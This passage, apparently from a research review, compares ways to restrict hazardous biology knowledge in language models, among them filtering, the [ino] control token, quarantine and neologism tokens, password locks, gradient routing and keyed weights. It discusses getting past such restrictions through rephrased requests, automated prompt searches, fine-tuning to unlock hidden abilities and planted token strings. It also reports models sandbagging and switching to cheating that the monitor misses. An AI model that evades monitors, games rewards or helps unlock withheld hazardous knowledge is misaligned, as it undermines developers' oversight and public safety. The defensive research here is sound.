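But the test was easier than the problem Lee and colleagues set out to solve. The model had to answer everyday requests, from which Rathi and Radford had removed the medical ones. Asking it to refuse medical questions while still answering biology questions would have been closer to refusing hazardous virology while still answering a student's questions about viruses. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar could pass their test and still refuse too many biology questions.

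Another of Rathi and Radford's experiments suggests that it might. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small filtered models to see whether the models could distinguish neurology from infectious disease, both part of the medicine that had been removed. The token-filtered models were much worse at this than unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several forbidden areas at once. This matters little to a developer who wants to block all of medicine, but a developer who wants to allow part of virology and block the rest needs that control.

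### Labelling errors and lost text

Filtering depends on a classifier to find hazardous text, just as Token Inoculation depends on its hazard score. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. When they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly suspicious. This hurts the model's performance on harmless subjects, though a large enough model may still learn them from the remaining text.

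Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical text behind. The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. Most of the other documents also contained some medical tokens, since only about 23% of all documents had none.

Glarou and Jaggi measured what this does to neighbouring knowledge. The figures below show how much each method raised the loss on the correct answers to test questions in their largest model, so a large increase is desirable for medicine and undesirable elsewhere:

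| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Either kind of filtering damaged knowledge of biology about a third as much as knowledge of medicine, and with DETER the ratio was about a seventh. So filtering, like unlearning and refusal training, damages a neighboring subject, and most of that damage doesn't show in the general average. DETER also makes some classifier errors more harmful. If the classifier mistakes a biology article for a medical one, the model can miss the article in training and then also be trained against it.

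Correcting a filter late is difficult. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through pretraining. A developer who finds a gap in the filter after training would have to retrain from scratch or use unlearning.

### Information in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that search tools can give a model capabilities its developers kept out of training. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well models use supplied text by having a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP's biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. A filtered model with circuit breaking added failed even when given the abstract. No combination of defences worked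 against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with access to the right paper could read it, so the model might add little. That seems less true of a model that can combine twenty papers and troubleshoot an experiment, but their questions don't test those abilities.

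The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a filtered model and give trusted users access to a database of dual-use papers. Like a control token, the database would let the company switch the knowledge on for certain users, but the knowledge would be stored outside the network, where the company could update it or open one part to one laboratory. However, a virologist needs a model that reasons well about the subject, and a model that looks facts up may reason much less well than one that has learned the field.

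### Different attackers and different customers

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different attackers in mind. A token is meant only for models that a company runs itself, while O'Brien et al. and Glarou and Jaggi worry about models that anyone can download and retrain. Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is valuable for downloadable models but matters much less for private ones.

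The two approaches do conflict when a private model serves both the public and approved scientists. If a refusal fails, a filtered model can reveal little, whereas a model with a token can give the original model's answer. But the filtered model can't serve the scientists on its own, so Rathi and Radford propose giving them a second model, made by training the filtered one further on the removed text. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for the developer, which partly answers Anthropic's objection that filtering requires two full training runs. The developer would still have to maintain and serve two models.

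They also conflict over whether the public would get better answers about harmless virology from a model that knows the hazardous part. Nobody appears to have tested this. O'Brien and colleagues have published filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, so another team could train the unfiltered one with Token Inoculation and the filtered one with refusals alone, then compare how many virology questions each answers correctly. But neither version has had chat training, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, which is close to the score from always choosing the longest option, so a clear answer would probably need a stronger pair of models.

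## Can the knowledge be reached without the token?

Lee and colleagues found that typing [ino] into a question doesn't unlock the hazardous biology knowledge that Token Inoculation leaves in a model, but they don't report success rates for jailbreaks. Two later studies of similar tokens found that ordinary words can sometimes have the same effect as the token, though both studies concern behaviour rather than knowledge.

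### The threat model

Lee and colleagues take their threat model, a description of what an attacker can see and do, from WMDP's developers. It assumes that the company keeps the weights and the tokenizer on its own machines, and that the attacker sees only the model's output and its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. It doesn't cover attackers who hold the weights.

Unlike SudoLM's key, the token's name does not have to be secret. [ino] is useful only to someone who can put it into the model's input as a single vocabulary item, in the right position. The company therefore has to protect its serving software rather than a password. A bug that let callers send special tokens would matter much more than publishing the token's name.

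The threat model lets the attacker see logits, but the tests cover only the written response. A model that writes a refusal still assigns some probability to A, B, C and D, and the correct letter might well have the highest of the four. WMDP's developers score their models by comparing these four probabilities. It would be easy to run the same check on a Token Inoculation model without its token, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. A company can avoid the problem by not returning logits.

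### Typing the token

In the chat test, Lee and colleagues also tried the obvious attack and added [ino] to the end of each question. In one version the tokenizer recognised it as the special token. In the other the tokenizer had no such entry and split the text into five ordinary pieces. These are the shares of questions that each model refused:

| Model | Added by the caller | WMDP-Bio | General biology | Virology | Non-science |
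|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Nothing | 86.3% | 20.4% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| | [ino] as one token | 88.8% | 32.1% | 38.0% | 0.1% |
| | [ino] in pieces | 97.3% | 50.4% | 77.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Nothing | 78.1% | 19.6% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| | [ino] as one token | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| | [ino] in pieces | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | Nothing | 85.0% | 13.1% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
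| | [ino] as one token | 94.9% | 29.4% | 45.2% | 0.0% |
| | [ino] in pieces | 90.3% | 15.4% | 26.5% | 0.0% |

The typed token never unlocked anything. All three models refused more hazardous questions with it than without it.

The likely reason is that [ino] works at the very start of the model's response, where only the company's software writes. A caller's text goes in the user's turn, before the markers that end that turn and open the response. The response then begins without [ino], a situation the fine-tuning data pairs with a refusal. Some services, however, let callers write the opening words of a response, which would leave the tokenizer as the only remaining barrier. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping [ino] out of anything a caller can send.

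The typed token also makes the models refuse harmless questions. On Qwen2.5-14B, refusals of virology questions rise from 25.3% to 38.0%, and to 77.7% when the tokenizer splits the token. Refusal selectivity falls from 0.71 to 0.57, and to 0.20 with the split token, so the higher refusal rate on hazardous questions comes mostly from general caution. Llama 3.1-8B refuses almost everything, including 99.2% of questions on non-science subjects.

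The single token might make the model more cautious because continued pretraining taught it that hazardous biology follows the token. That can't explain why the split version has the same effect, since the model never trained on those five pieces as a marker. Perhaps any strange string at the end of a question makes these models more cautious, but Lee and colleagues didn't test an unrelated one.

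A caller who types the token mostly harms themselves. But someone could also put the token's string in a document or web page to stop a model from helping people who paste in the document or whose AI agents read the page. The company can easily prevent this by deleting the string from all incoming text.

### Attacks without the token

Someone who wants hazardous answers doesn't need a trick for every question. Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 13.7% of the WMDP-Bio questions when nobody typed anything unusual. An attacker can also ask again in different words. If each new wording had an independent chance $q$ of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in $n$ attempts would be

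$$1 - (1-q)^n,$$

or about 77% for ten attempts with $q = 0.137$. The attempts would not really be independent, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse a similar one. Still, a refusal rate measured with one wording per question overstates the protection against a patient attacker.

Lee and colleagues give no results for jailbreak prompts, requests spread over a long conversation, automated prompt searches or fine-tuning by a customer. They do show that a company can add another round of refusal training, using jailbreak prompts, after Token Inoculation. They tested this on the models that write out their answers. After the extra training, the Token Inoculation model answered 1.3% of the hazardous questions correctly without the token and 43.6% with it, so the token still worked as a switch. But they don't report how often jailbreaks worked before or after that round.

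Lee and colleagues also don't report the hardened model's virology score without the token, which could be low. After the same round of hardening, the plain refusal model's share of correct virology answers fell from 21.7% to 3.6%. (They measured the 3.6% with [ino] present, but the token has no special function in that model.) If the Token Inoculation model's score without the token fell by a similar amount, hardening would remove the method's main advantage for ordinary users.

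### A quarantine token for bad behaviour

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tested whether words related to a token can replace it. A neologism here is a new vocabulary item whose meaning comes entirely from the developer's training documents. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed training data without becoming generally harmful, so they tried to confine the harmful part to a "quarantine" token.

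They started with Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA base model with 120 billion weights, and trained it in three steps:

1. In midtraining, the model read 300 million tokens of artificial documents about the quarantine token, mixed with 300 million tokens of ordinary text. A typical document showed an AI system giving terrible advice in quarantine mode, with a note explaining that it behaves well outside the mode. As in Token Inoculation, the loss skipped the token itself, and a version without this mask was less safe.
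2. The model learned to chat from 200,000 ordinary conversations.
3. The model trained on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. Each began with a system prompt that placed the model in the quarantine context, in one of 64 wordings.

O'Brien and colleagues then removed the token and asked new questions of the same kind, plus six sets of questions about other misaligned behaviour. A comparison model had the same training without the special documents, and its tokenizer treated the quarantine token as ordinary text. The rates of misaligned answers were:

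| Model and system prompt | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, plain prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Quarantine model, plain prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Quarantine model, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Quarantine model, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine model, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The documents more than halved the risky advice, but a system prompt with the ordinary word "quarantine" brought all of it back. O'Brien and colleagues had kept that word out of the documents, so the model can't have learned from them that it means the same as the token. The word doesn't cause bad advice on its own either, since all of these prompts gave a risky-advice rate of 0.00 before the third step.

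The leak could come from the meaning of the words or from the form of the prompt. The test prompts, like many of the training prompts, resembled "You are an AI assistant in … mode", and O'Brien and colleagues did not test a neutral word in the same sentence. A reinforcement learning experiment suggests that meaning matters at least somewhat. They asked the trained models for English synonyms of the token and tried the three most frequent replies. Only "quarantine" worked about as well as the token. When they told the models that they were *not* in the mode, no model from the three training runs took this to mean it should behave well.

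During reinforcement learning, models with a mask that kept them from writing the token invented names for the mode, such as "elcome mode", and gave dangerous advice under those names. A model trained with [ino] has the same kind of mask, which stops it from writing that token but not from describing the same context in other words.

### Sensitivity to model size and data

The method worked best on the model O'Brien and colleagues had tuned it for. It wasn't consistently effective on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it clearly reduced the other misaligned behaviour but not the risky advice. Developers therefore can't assume that settings from a small test will work on a larger model.

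More documents didn't reliably help either. Ten million tokens had little effect. The rate of risky advice was lowest at 300 million tokens (0.26 in a fresh run) and rose to 0.38 at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn conditions and negations poorly from documents, so after enough reading, the examples of bad behaviour influence the model more than the statement that they belong only in quarantine. Token Inoculation uses much less text. It may also avoid this problem because it just puts marks before the sentences and includes no such statements.

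Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well as the quarantine token and took less effort. Training under 64 versions of a plain instruction to give harmful advice led to less risky advice than training with the token, and about as much other misaligned behaviour. It also better preserved harmless habits such as writing in capitals. The quarantine token did better in one reinforcement learning experiment, where the model trained on the broadest set of documents stayed safe in every run and inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But a new model trained on the same amount of those documents did much worse in that experiment, so the success may have been partly luck.

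### A trained word that the company deletes

Any user can type an English inoculation prompt. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes try to fix this leak by replacing the prompt with a new token. They train the token to stand for the unwanted trait, then delete its embedding before serving the model.

They first add the token to a frozen model, starting both its input vector $e$ and its output vector $u$ as copies of those for the word "thing". They collect about a thousand requests, each with one answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and turn them into questions such as which of two answers contains more of the new word. Training then minimises

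$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p_{\theta, e, u}(a \mid q)$$

over questions $q$ and correct responses $a$, changing only $e$ and $u$. A small penalty keeps the two vectors from growing longer than those of typical words. Next, they freeze the token and fine-tune the model on 5,000 examples. Half show the trait with the token as the entire system prompt, and half are clean examples under other prompts.

In the test on reckless extreme-sports advice, the finished models received the English instruction "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." or one of four close variants, followed by eight open questions on unrelated subjects. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when trained under the English instruction and 0.1% when trained under the new token. These figures compare two ways of training, not one model before and after. The comparison is fairer when the English-instruction model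 has the same clean examples as the new-token model, and the rates are then 27.9% and 0.1%.

Africa and Holmes also tried 21 prompts that included translations, malicious personas and imitations of the token. With the most effective prompt, the new-token models' advice on sports and finance scored at most 0.02 higher for danger than the untouched model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their medical advice scored 0.12 to 0.27 higher. When Africa and Holmes later counted only dangerous advice that was believable, one persona prompt raised the rate of such advice on sports by 37 percentage points in Gemma, another of their three models.

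### Why an untrained token is not enough

Two control experiments are relevant to how developers choose tokens like [ino]. In the first, Africa and Holmes skipped the word training and left the token as a copy of "thing". On Qwen, the token raised the danger score by 0.52, and typing "thing" raised it by 0.47. In the second, they gave the token random vectors. Typing the letter "z" then raised the score by 0.27, probably because the model had learned to respond to any one-token system prompt.

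To see how close typed text comes to a token, they recorded the model's internal state $h_z$ under the token and its states $h_i$ under about 1,040 typed prompts. They define isolation as

$$I = \frac{\min_i \lVert h_z - h_i \rVert}{\operatorname{median}_i \min_{j \neq i} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert},$$

the distance from the token to the nearest typed prompt, divided by the usual distance between neighbouring typed prompts. For sports advice, the trained token scored 7.9 on Qwen, 2.7 on Gemma and 22.4 on OLMo, the third model. Nearly all typed prompts scored below about 2 by the same measure, and the copy of "thing" scored between 0.2 and 1.3. On Gemma and OLMo, the trained token stood apart only after fine-tuning under it.

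The word used to initialize the token also matters. When Africa and Holmes initialized it from "dangerous" instead of "thing", English prompts could reach the trait again, and the misalignment rate under the typed instruction on Gemma was 23%, compared with 5.6% for "thing". Lee and colleagues initialized [ino] from biology words such as "virus" in two of their models. Continued pretraining may have moved the token well away from those words, and callers can't normally write in the token's position. But Lee and colleagues typed only the token's own name, so their tests don't show whether the biology words have a similar effect.

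The trained token failed on two other traits. One was sycophancy, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. With no special prompt, Qwen did this 27.4% of the time after training with the new token, 17.7% after training with an English instruction and 29.8% with no inoculation. The token was well isolated there too, but the model had learned the habit in general and showed it without the token. The other trait was harassment. When Africa and Holmes told Qwen to be very mean, its harassment score was 50 out of 100 after training with the new token and 25 after training with the English instruction. Qwen had already scored 59 under the same prompt before any of this training, so there was little new behavior to hide behind the token.

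An automated search also used the model's weights to write the system prompt. The resulting prompts produced believable dangerous advice in 71% of Gemma's sports answers and 42% of OLMo's, but only 4% of Qwen's. They were mostly garbled text with explicit requests for bad advice, and they did not resemble the token inside the model. Some prompts found using the English-instruction model's weights also worked on Gemma's new-token model, so an attacker may not need the target's exact weights.

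The third step of Inoculation Midtraining fine-tunes the model under the trained token. So Africa and Holmes can't be right, as stated, to suggest that the quarantine token did worse than plain inoculation prompting because O'Brien and colleagues left out such fine-tuning. The English sentences around the quarantine token may explain part of its leak. In one of Africa and Holmes's variants, an untrained token sat inside an English sentence, and the model had a danger score of 0.71 when given that sentence with a stand-in for the token. [ino] has no such sentence around it. Token Inoculation also shows the model the same questions with and without the token, which makes it harder for the wording of a question to unlock the knowledge by itself.

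### From reckless advice to virology

For a behaviour such as reckless advice, the main worry is that it reaches people who asked an ordinary question, so the rate under a plain prompt matters most. But someone who gets detailed help with a pathogen has asked for it deliberately and repeatedly. The most relevant results for knowledge are therefore those from prompts that try to bring out the hidden trait, and in both studies these are the less encouraging results.

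Token Inoculation trains the model to refuse direct requests for the hazardous knowledge, so it should resist them better than the other two methods, which don't train refusal. The clean examples in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, for instance, show good advice but don't show the model declining a request for bad advice.

In another respect it should be weaker, because any prompt that gets past the refusals can draw on biology the model learned before it saw [ino], even if the token is perfectly isolated. The automated search shows how this might happen, since it never imitated the token but still succeeded on two of three models.

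So the warnings from these studies carry over better than the good results. The 0.1% for sports advice is almost no evidence about hazardous virology. But the effect of the word "quarantine" suggests a test Lee and colleagues could easily run, which is to put words associated with biology or with special permission into the system prompt and see whether refusals of WMDP-Bio questions fall.

### What a little fine-tuning can undo

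In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how easily someone could restore a hidden ability by training. They trained models with 7 billion weights to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. They wanted to help auditors find hidden abilities, but an attacker could use the same methods.

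On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many there were. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations but could tell right answers from wrong ones, reinforcement learning still often worked, provided the locked model already got some answers right.

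Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had its own password. If each field had its own token, a customer with permission to train on one field might therefore weaken the locks on the others. Fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective at unlocking the locked ones.

Greenblatt and colleagues also compared early and late locking in a toy model with 18 million weights. An attacker needed two to four times as much data to unlock the model when it had been locked from the first step of training. If that held for large models, marking hazardous text throughout pretraining would make Token Inoculation only slightly harder to undo.

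More recently, Africa and Holmes tested a made-up five-letter password that unlocked reckless advice. When the password itself was forbidden, altered spellings or wrong passwords still raised the danger score 0.14 to 0.55 above the untouched model's. SudoLM tested only random wrong keys, so its tests would have missed this weakness.

These results matter to any company that lets customers fine-tune its models. Lee and colleagues' threat model doesn't cover such customers, who can change the weights without seeing them. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities by performing poorly rather than refusing, but they cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning also removed safety training. Rejecting training data that contains hazardous biology may not be enough, since Maini and colleagues found that fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened refusals. A better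 precaution might be to repeat the refusal training after each customer's fine-tuning and check the WMDP-Bio refusal rate before serving the model. The hardening experiment suggests that [ino] would still work afterwards for approved users.

Anyone who downloads the weights can skip all these checks. A developer could delete the embedding of [ino] before releasing a model, as Africa and Holmes do with their token, but someone with the weights could still remove the refusals by fine-tuning or search for a prompt that gets past them. Lee and colleagues accept that an open release would need other defences that act on the weights.

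## Would removable weights make a better switch than a token?

Token Inoculation leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, so any prompt that gets past the refusals can elicit it. A developer could instead confine that knowledge to a known part of the network and leave that part out when serving the public, so that a jailbreak would expose much less of it. This is difficult because ordinary training spreads what a model learns across its weights.

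### Gradient routing

A model learns through many small corrections. After each batch of text $x$, the training software works out how the loss $L$ would change if each weight $\theta_j$ changed slightly. This quantity is the gradient, and the software moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

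where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every weight that contributed to the prediction can receive a correction, so a virology paper changes many of the same weights as a recipe.

Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), adds a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the correction becomes

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

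When $m_j(x) = 0$, the model still uses weight $j$ to make its prediction, but training on text $x$ does not change that weight. If the developer sets the mask to 0 for the general weights on virology text, the model can store what it learns from that text only in the remaining weights. Deleting those weights after training should remove the knowledge.

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that the labels don't have to be complete. They trained a model with 303 million weights and routed what it learned from only one word, "California", to one of the many numbers that pass between layers. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption, meaning that once part of a network specialises in the labelled examples, it also takes in related unlabelled material.

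### GRAM: a module for each hazardous field

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to dual-use knowledge, using a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The work came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

Each layer of a language model contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps a large MLP for general knowledge, the core, and adds a small group of extra neurons, a module, for each hazardous category. With four categories, the output of the block is

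$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_i$ is module $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In the more realistic experiments, each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

When the model reads virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from it. In the main experiments, Roland and colleagues froze the general weights on only 50% to 70% of the hazardous batches, because freezing them every time made the model worse at both general text and the hazardous fields. Anthropic's summary describes them simply as frozen on hazardous text. When the model reads general text, the general weights learn. A randomly chosen module is sometimes on as well, so that the general weights work with or without it.

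At serving, the company can turn each module on or off independently, which gives

$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 2^4 = 16$$

configurations. One has no modules, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has all four. A vetted virology laboratory could have the virology module without the cybersecurity one, whereas [ino] releases everything the model associates with it. Filtering would need 16 training runs to produce the same range.

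The main experiments turned on at most one module at a time. Roland and colleagues also tested all four together, and the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on. When they did the same with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights trained on top of a filtered model, the adapters interfered with one another and performance fell in every field.

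### Tests from children's stories to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues judged their models by how well they predicted text, using a measure called the compute ratio. Let $s(\ell)$ be the training step at which an ordinary model, trained on everything, reached loss $\ell$ on some subject. If that model finished with loss $\ell_0$ and the model being tested has loss $\ell_m$, the ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{s(\ell_m)}{s(\ell_0)}.$$

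A ratio of 0.5 means that the tested model predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

They began with two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, treating four topics, such as alien encounters, as if they were hazardous. The models had 26 million weights. Higher is better in the first two columns of results and lower is better in the last two:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
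|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering closely, with one training run instead of five. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible, removed less, and a little retraining restored almost all of what it had removed. But a ratio of 0.77 means the model is still far from ignorant of the unwanted text. Filtering gives no lower a ratio, probably because stories about aliens have so much in common with other stories.

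The developer can partly control this by choosing the share of hazardous batches on which the core learns. When the core learned from none of them, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept topics. When it learned from all of them, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04. Stronger isolation therefore leaves approved users with less of the knowledge they are supposed to receive.

For a more realistic test, the team trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, on both the fields it kept and those it removed, with a fifth of the training compute. The LoRA adapters did the same, which makes them a serious alternative to GRAM when a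 customer needs only one field.

The last set of experiments covered seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, in the configuration that keeps virology and removes the other three fields. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. As the models grew, those without a field fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size at predicting that field, though they still predicted it better than smaller models without it did. The evidence is weakest for the largest models because there was only one run each at 2 and 5 billion weights. GRAM's virology result at 5 billion was also oddly good, which the team attributes to its settings.

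### Retraining a model after deleting its modules

To test whether the deleted knowledge was gone, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each missing field, making up to 200 passes through the text and keeping the best result. In the 800-million-weight models, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while the MaxEnt models recovered most of what they had lost.

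This is a light attack. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, more than 500 times as many. Roland and colleagues call their attacker limited and expect a stronger one to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

Larger models also seemed harder to retrain, but this is partly a result of how the test was designed. The attacker always had the same half a million tokens, while the original training text grew with the model. By the proportions in the paper, the attacker's text on each field equaled about 22% of what the smallest model had trained on in that field, but only 0.2% of what the largest had.

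### What would GRAM do to a virology student's questions?

Roland and colleagues measured only prediction loss and did not ask these models any questions about viruses, so there is no WMDP-Bio score to compare with Token Inoculation's 17.9%. Much of the loss on a virology paper comes from ordinary scientific English. A model could therefore lose most of its hazardous facts with little change in prediction loss, or keep a few dangerous ones despite a large change.

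The module also separates hazardous knowledge from ordinary knowledge much less precisely than the token does. The virology module learned from virology papers in general, so it holds vaccine research along with anything dangerous. Turning it off would take specialist virology away from the public, whereas Qwen2.5-14B with Token Inoculation refused about 20% to 30% of ordinary virology questions, depending on the test. A developer could route only the hazardous papers to the module, but would need something like Lee and colleagues' hazard score to find them. The GRAM team warns that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

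They also don't know how GRAM interacts with the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could blur the separation. An assistant without its virology module might also make up answers, as Rathi and Radford's filtered model did about botulism, so the company would probably still want refusal training.

In July 2026, the team said that GRAM had not been applied to Anthropic's production models, and Anthropic added that it was "not sure it ever will be".

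### Selective Gradient Masking and missing labels

The strongest argument for routing over filtering is that classifiers miss things. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues studied this with Selective Gradient Masking, a method close to GRAM that reserves a few neurons and one attention head in each layer for the unwanted subject. It treats text differently depending on the label:

| Label | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
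|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Clearly something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Uncertain | All | All |

In a test with a 64-million-weight model, they trained on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, in the uncertain group. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

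$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues also found that unlabelled Spanish text produced the largest corrections, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved part, as we would expect if absorption occurs.

Spanish is easy to separate from English, so the second experiment is more relevant. It compared Selective Gradient Masking with two data filters as ways to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. One filter dropped only the articles classified as biology, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective Gradient Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. However, it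 slowed the learning of general knowledge by an amount equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

Fine-tuning took 350 steps to bring the biology back, seven times as many as for RMU, but undoing strict filtering took just as many.

GRAM showed a similar tolerance for missing labels when Roland and colleagues hid half of them from models with 400 million weights. With all modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the hazardous fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters. Token Inoculation has not shown this tolerance, because hazardous accuracy rose when Lee and colleagues marked too few sentences.

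However, the labels in both deliberate tests were missing at random. A real classifier tends to miss the same kind of document, such as an account of a biological attack that reads like an outbreak report. Absorption might work less well on such documents, because few similar ones would have labels. The GRAM team lists this as an open question.

### A key that rearranges the weights

A developer can publish a GRAM model without its hazardous modules, but anyone who receives a module also receives the knowledge in it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to publish all the weights and still keep some abilities locked. Without a key, its Tiered Language Models run as published. The key is a list of swaps between neurons or attention heads in different layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. An authorised user's software makes the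 swaps to unlock the abilities, which moves the weights without changing their values. For a model with 650 million weights, the key takes up about 13 kilobytes.

Rearranging a finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. During pretraining, the movable weights learn only through the keyed arrangement, while the other weights learn through both. The public arrangement therefore learns to rely mostly on the fixed weights. The developer then fine-tunes only the movable weights on private data, minimising

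$$L = L_{\text{private}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{now}}\big).$$

The left-hand term is the keyed model's loss on the private data. The other term measures how far fine-tuning has moved the public model's predictions, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that change.

El Feghali and colleagues used a key to unlock three things:

- **Spanish.** The keyed 650-million-weight model learned to predict Spanish text, and the public one did not improve.
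- **Following instructions.** The keyed model's win rate on a standard test rose from about 50% to over 85%, while the public model's fell to about 15%.
- **Invented facts.** A model with 180 million weights recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it.

The team also used the biographies to test security. An attacker who fine-tuned the public model on half of them recovered none of the others, even after 100 passes. Applying up to 90% of the correct key also recovered almost nothing. These results are promising, but facts about invented people are unrelated to one another. A skill might come back more easily because each example helps with the rest, as happened with password-locked models. The team also found that the movable weights are partly recognisable by their size, and did not prove that a cleverer search couldn't recover the key.

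Removable weights would still leave two practical problems for hazardous biology. The public model must not learn the material in ordinary pretraining, so the developer still has to filter the text. And if an approved user leaks the key, the developer can't recall the published weights, whereas a company serving [ino] can stop adding the token.

### A hidden token against routed weights

The only direct comparison of a hidden token with routed weights tested behaviour rather than knowledge. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes compared GRAFT, a form of gradient routing, with their own method, which ties an unwanted behaviour to a trained token and then deletes the token.

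*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRAFT for cases where an automatic monitor catches only some of a model's bad behaviour. GRAFT adds two sets of neurons, "retain" and "forget", to a finished model. Only the forget neurons learn from examples that the monitor flags, and the developer deletes these neurons before serving the model. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion weights could cheat at an arithmetic game in several ways, but the monitor detected only one. When Ward and colleagues penalised the flagged cheating, the model switched to another kind on about 26% of its attempts. GRAFT brought all kinds of cheating close to zero and still improved the model's arithmetic. A fine-tuning version also worked on a model with 32 billion weights.

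Africa and Holmes trained three models on reckless sports advice that also contained a harmless trait they wanted to keep, a habit of adding historical background. They scored the finished models' advice for danger from 0 to 1 under prompts that didn't ask for anything reckless:

| Model | Danger, hidden token | Danger, GRAFT | Wanted trait kept, hidden token | Wanted trait kept, GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
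| Qwen | 0.12 | 0.08 | 99% | 89% |
| Gemma | 0.12 | 0.08 | 89% | 13% |
| OLMo | 0.22 | 0.11 | 49% | 76% |

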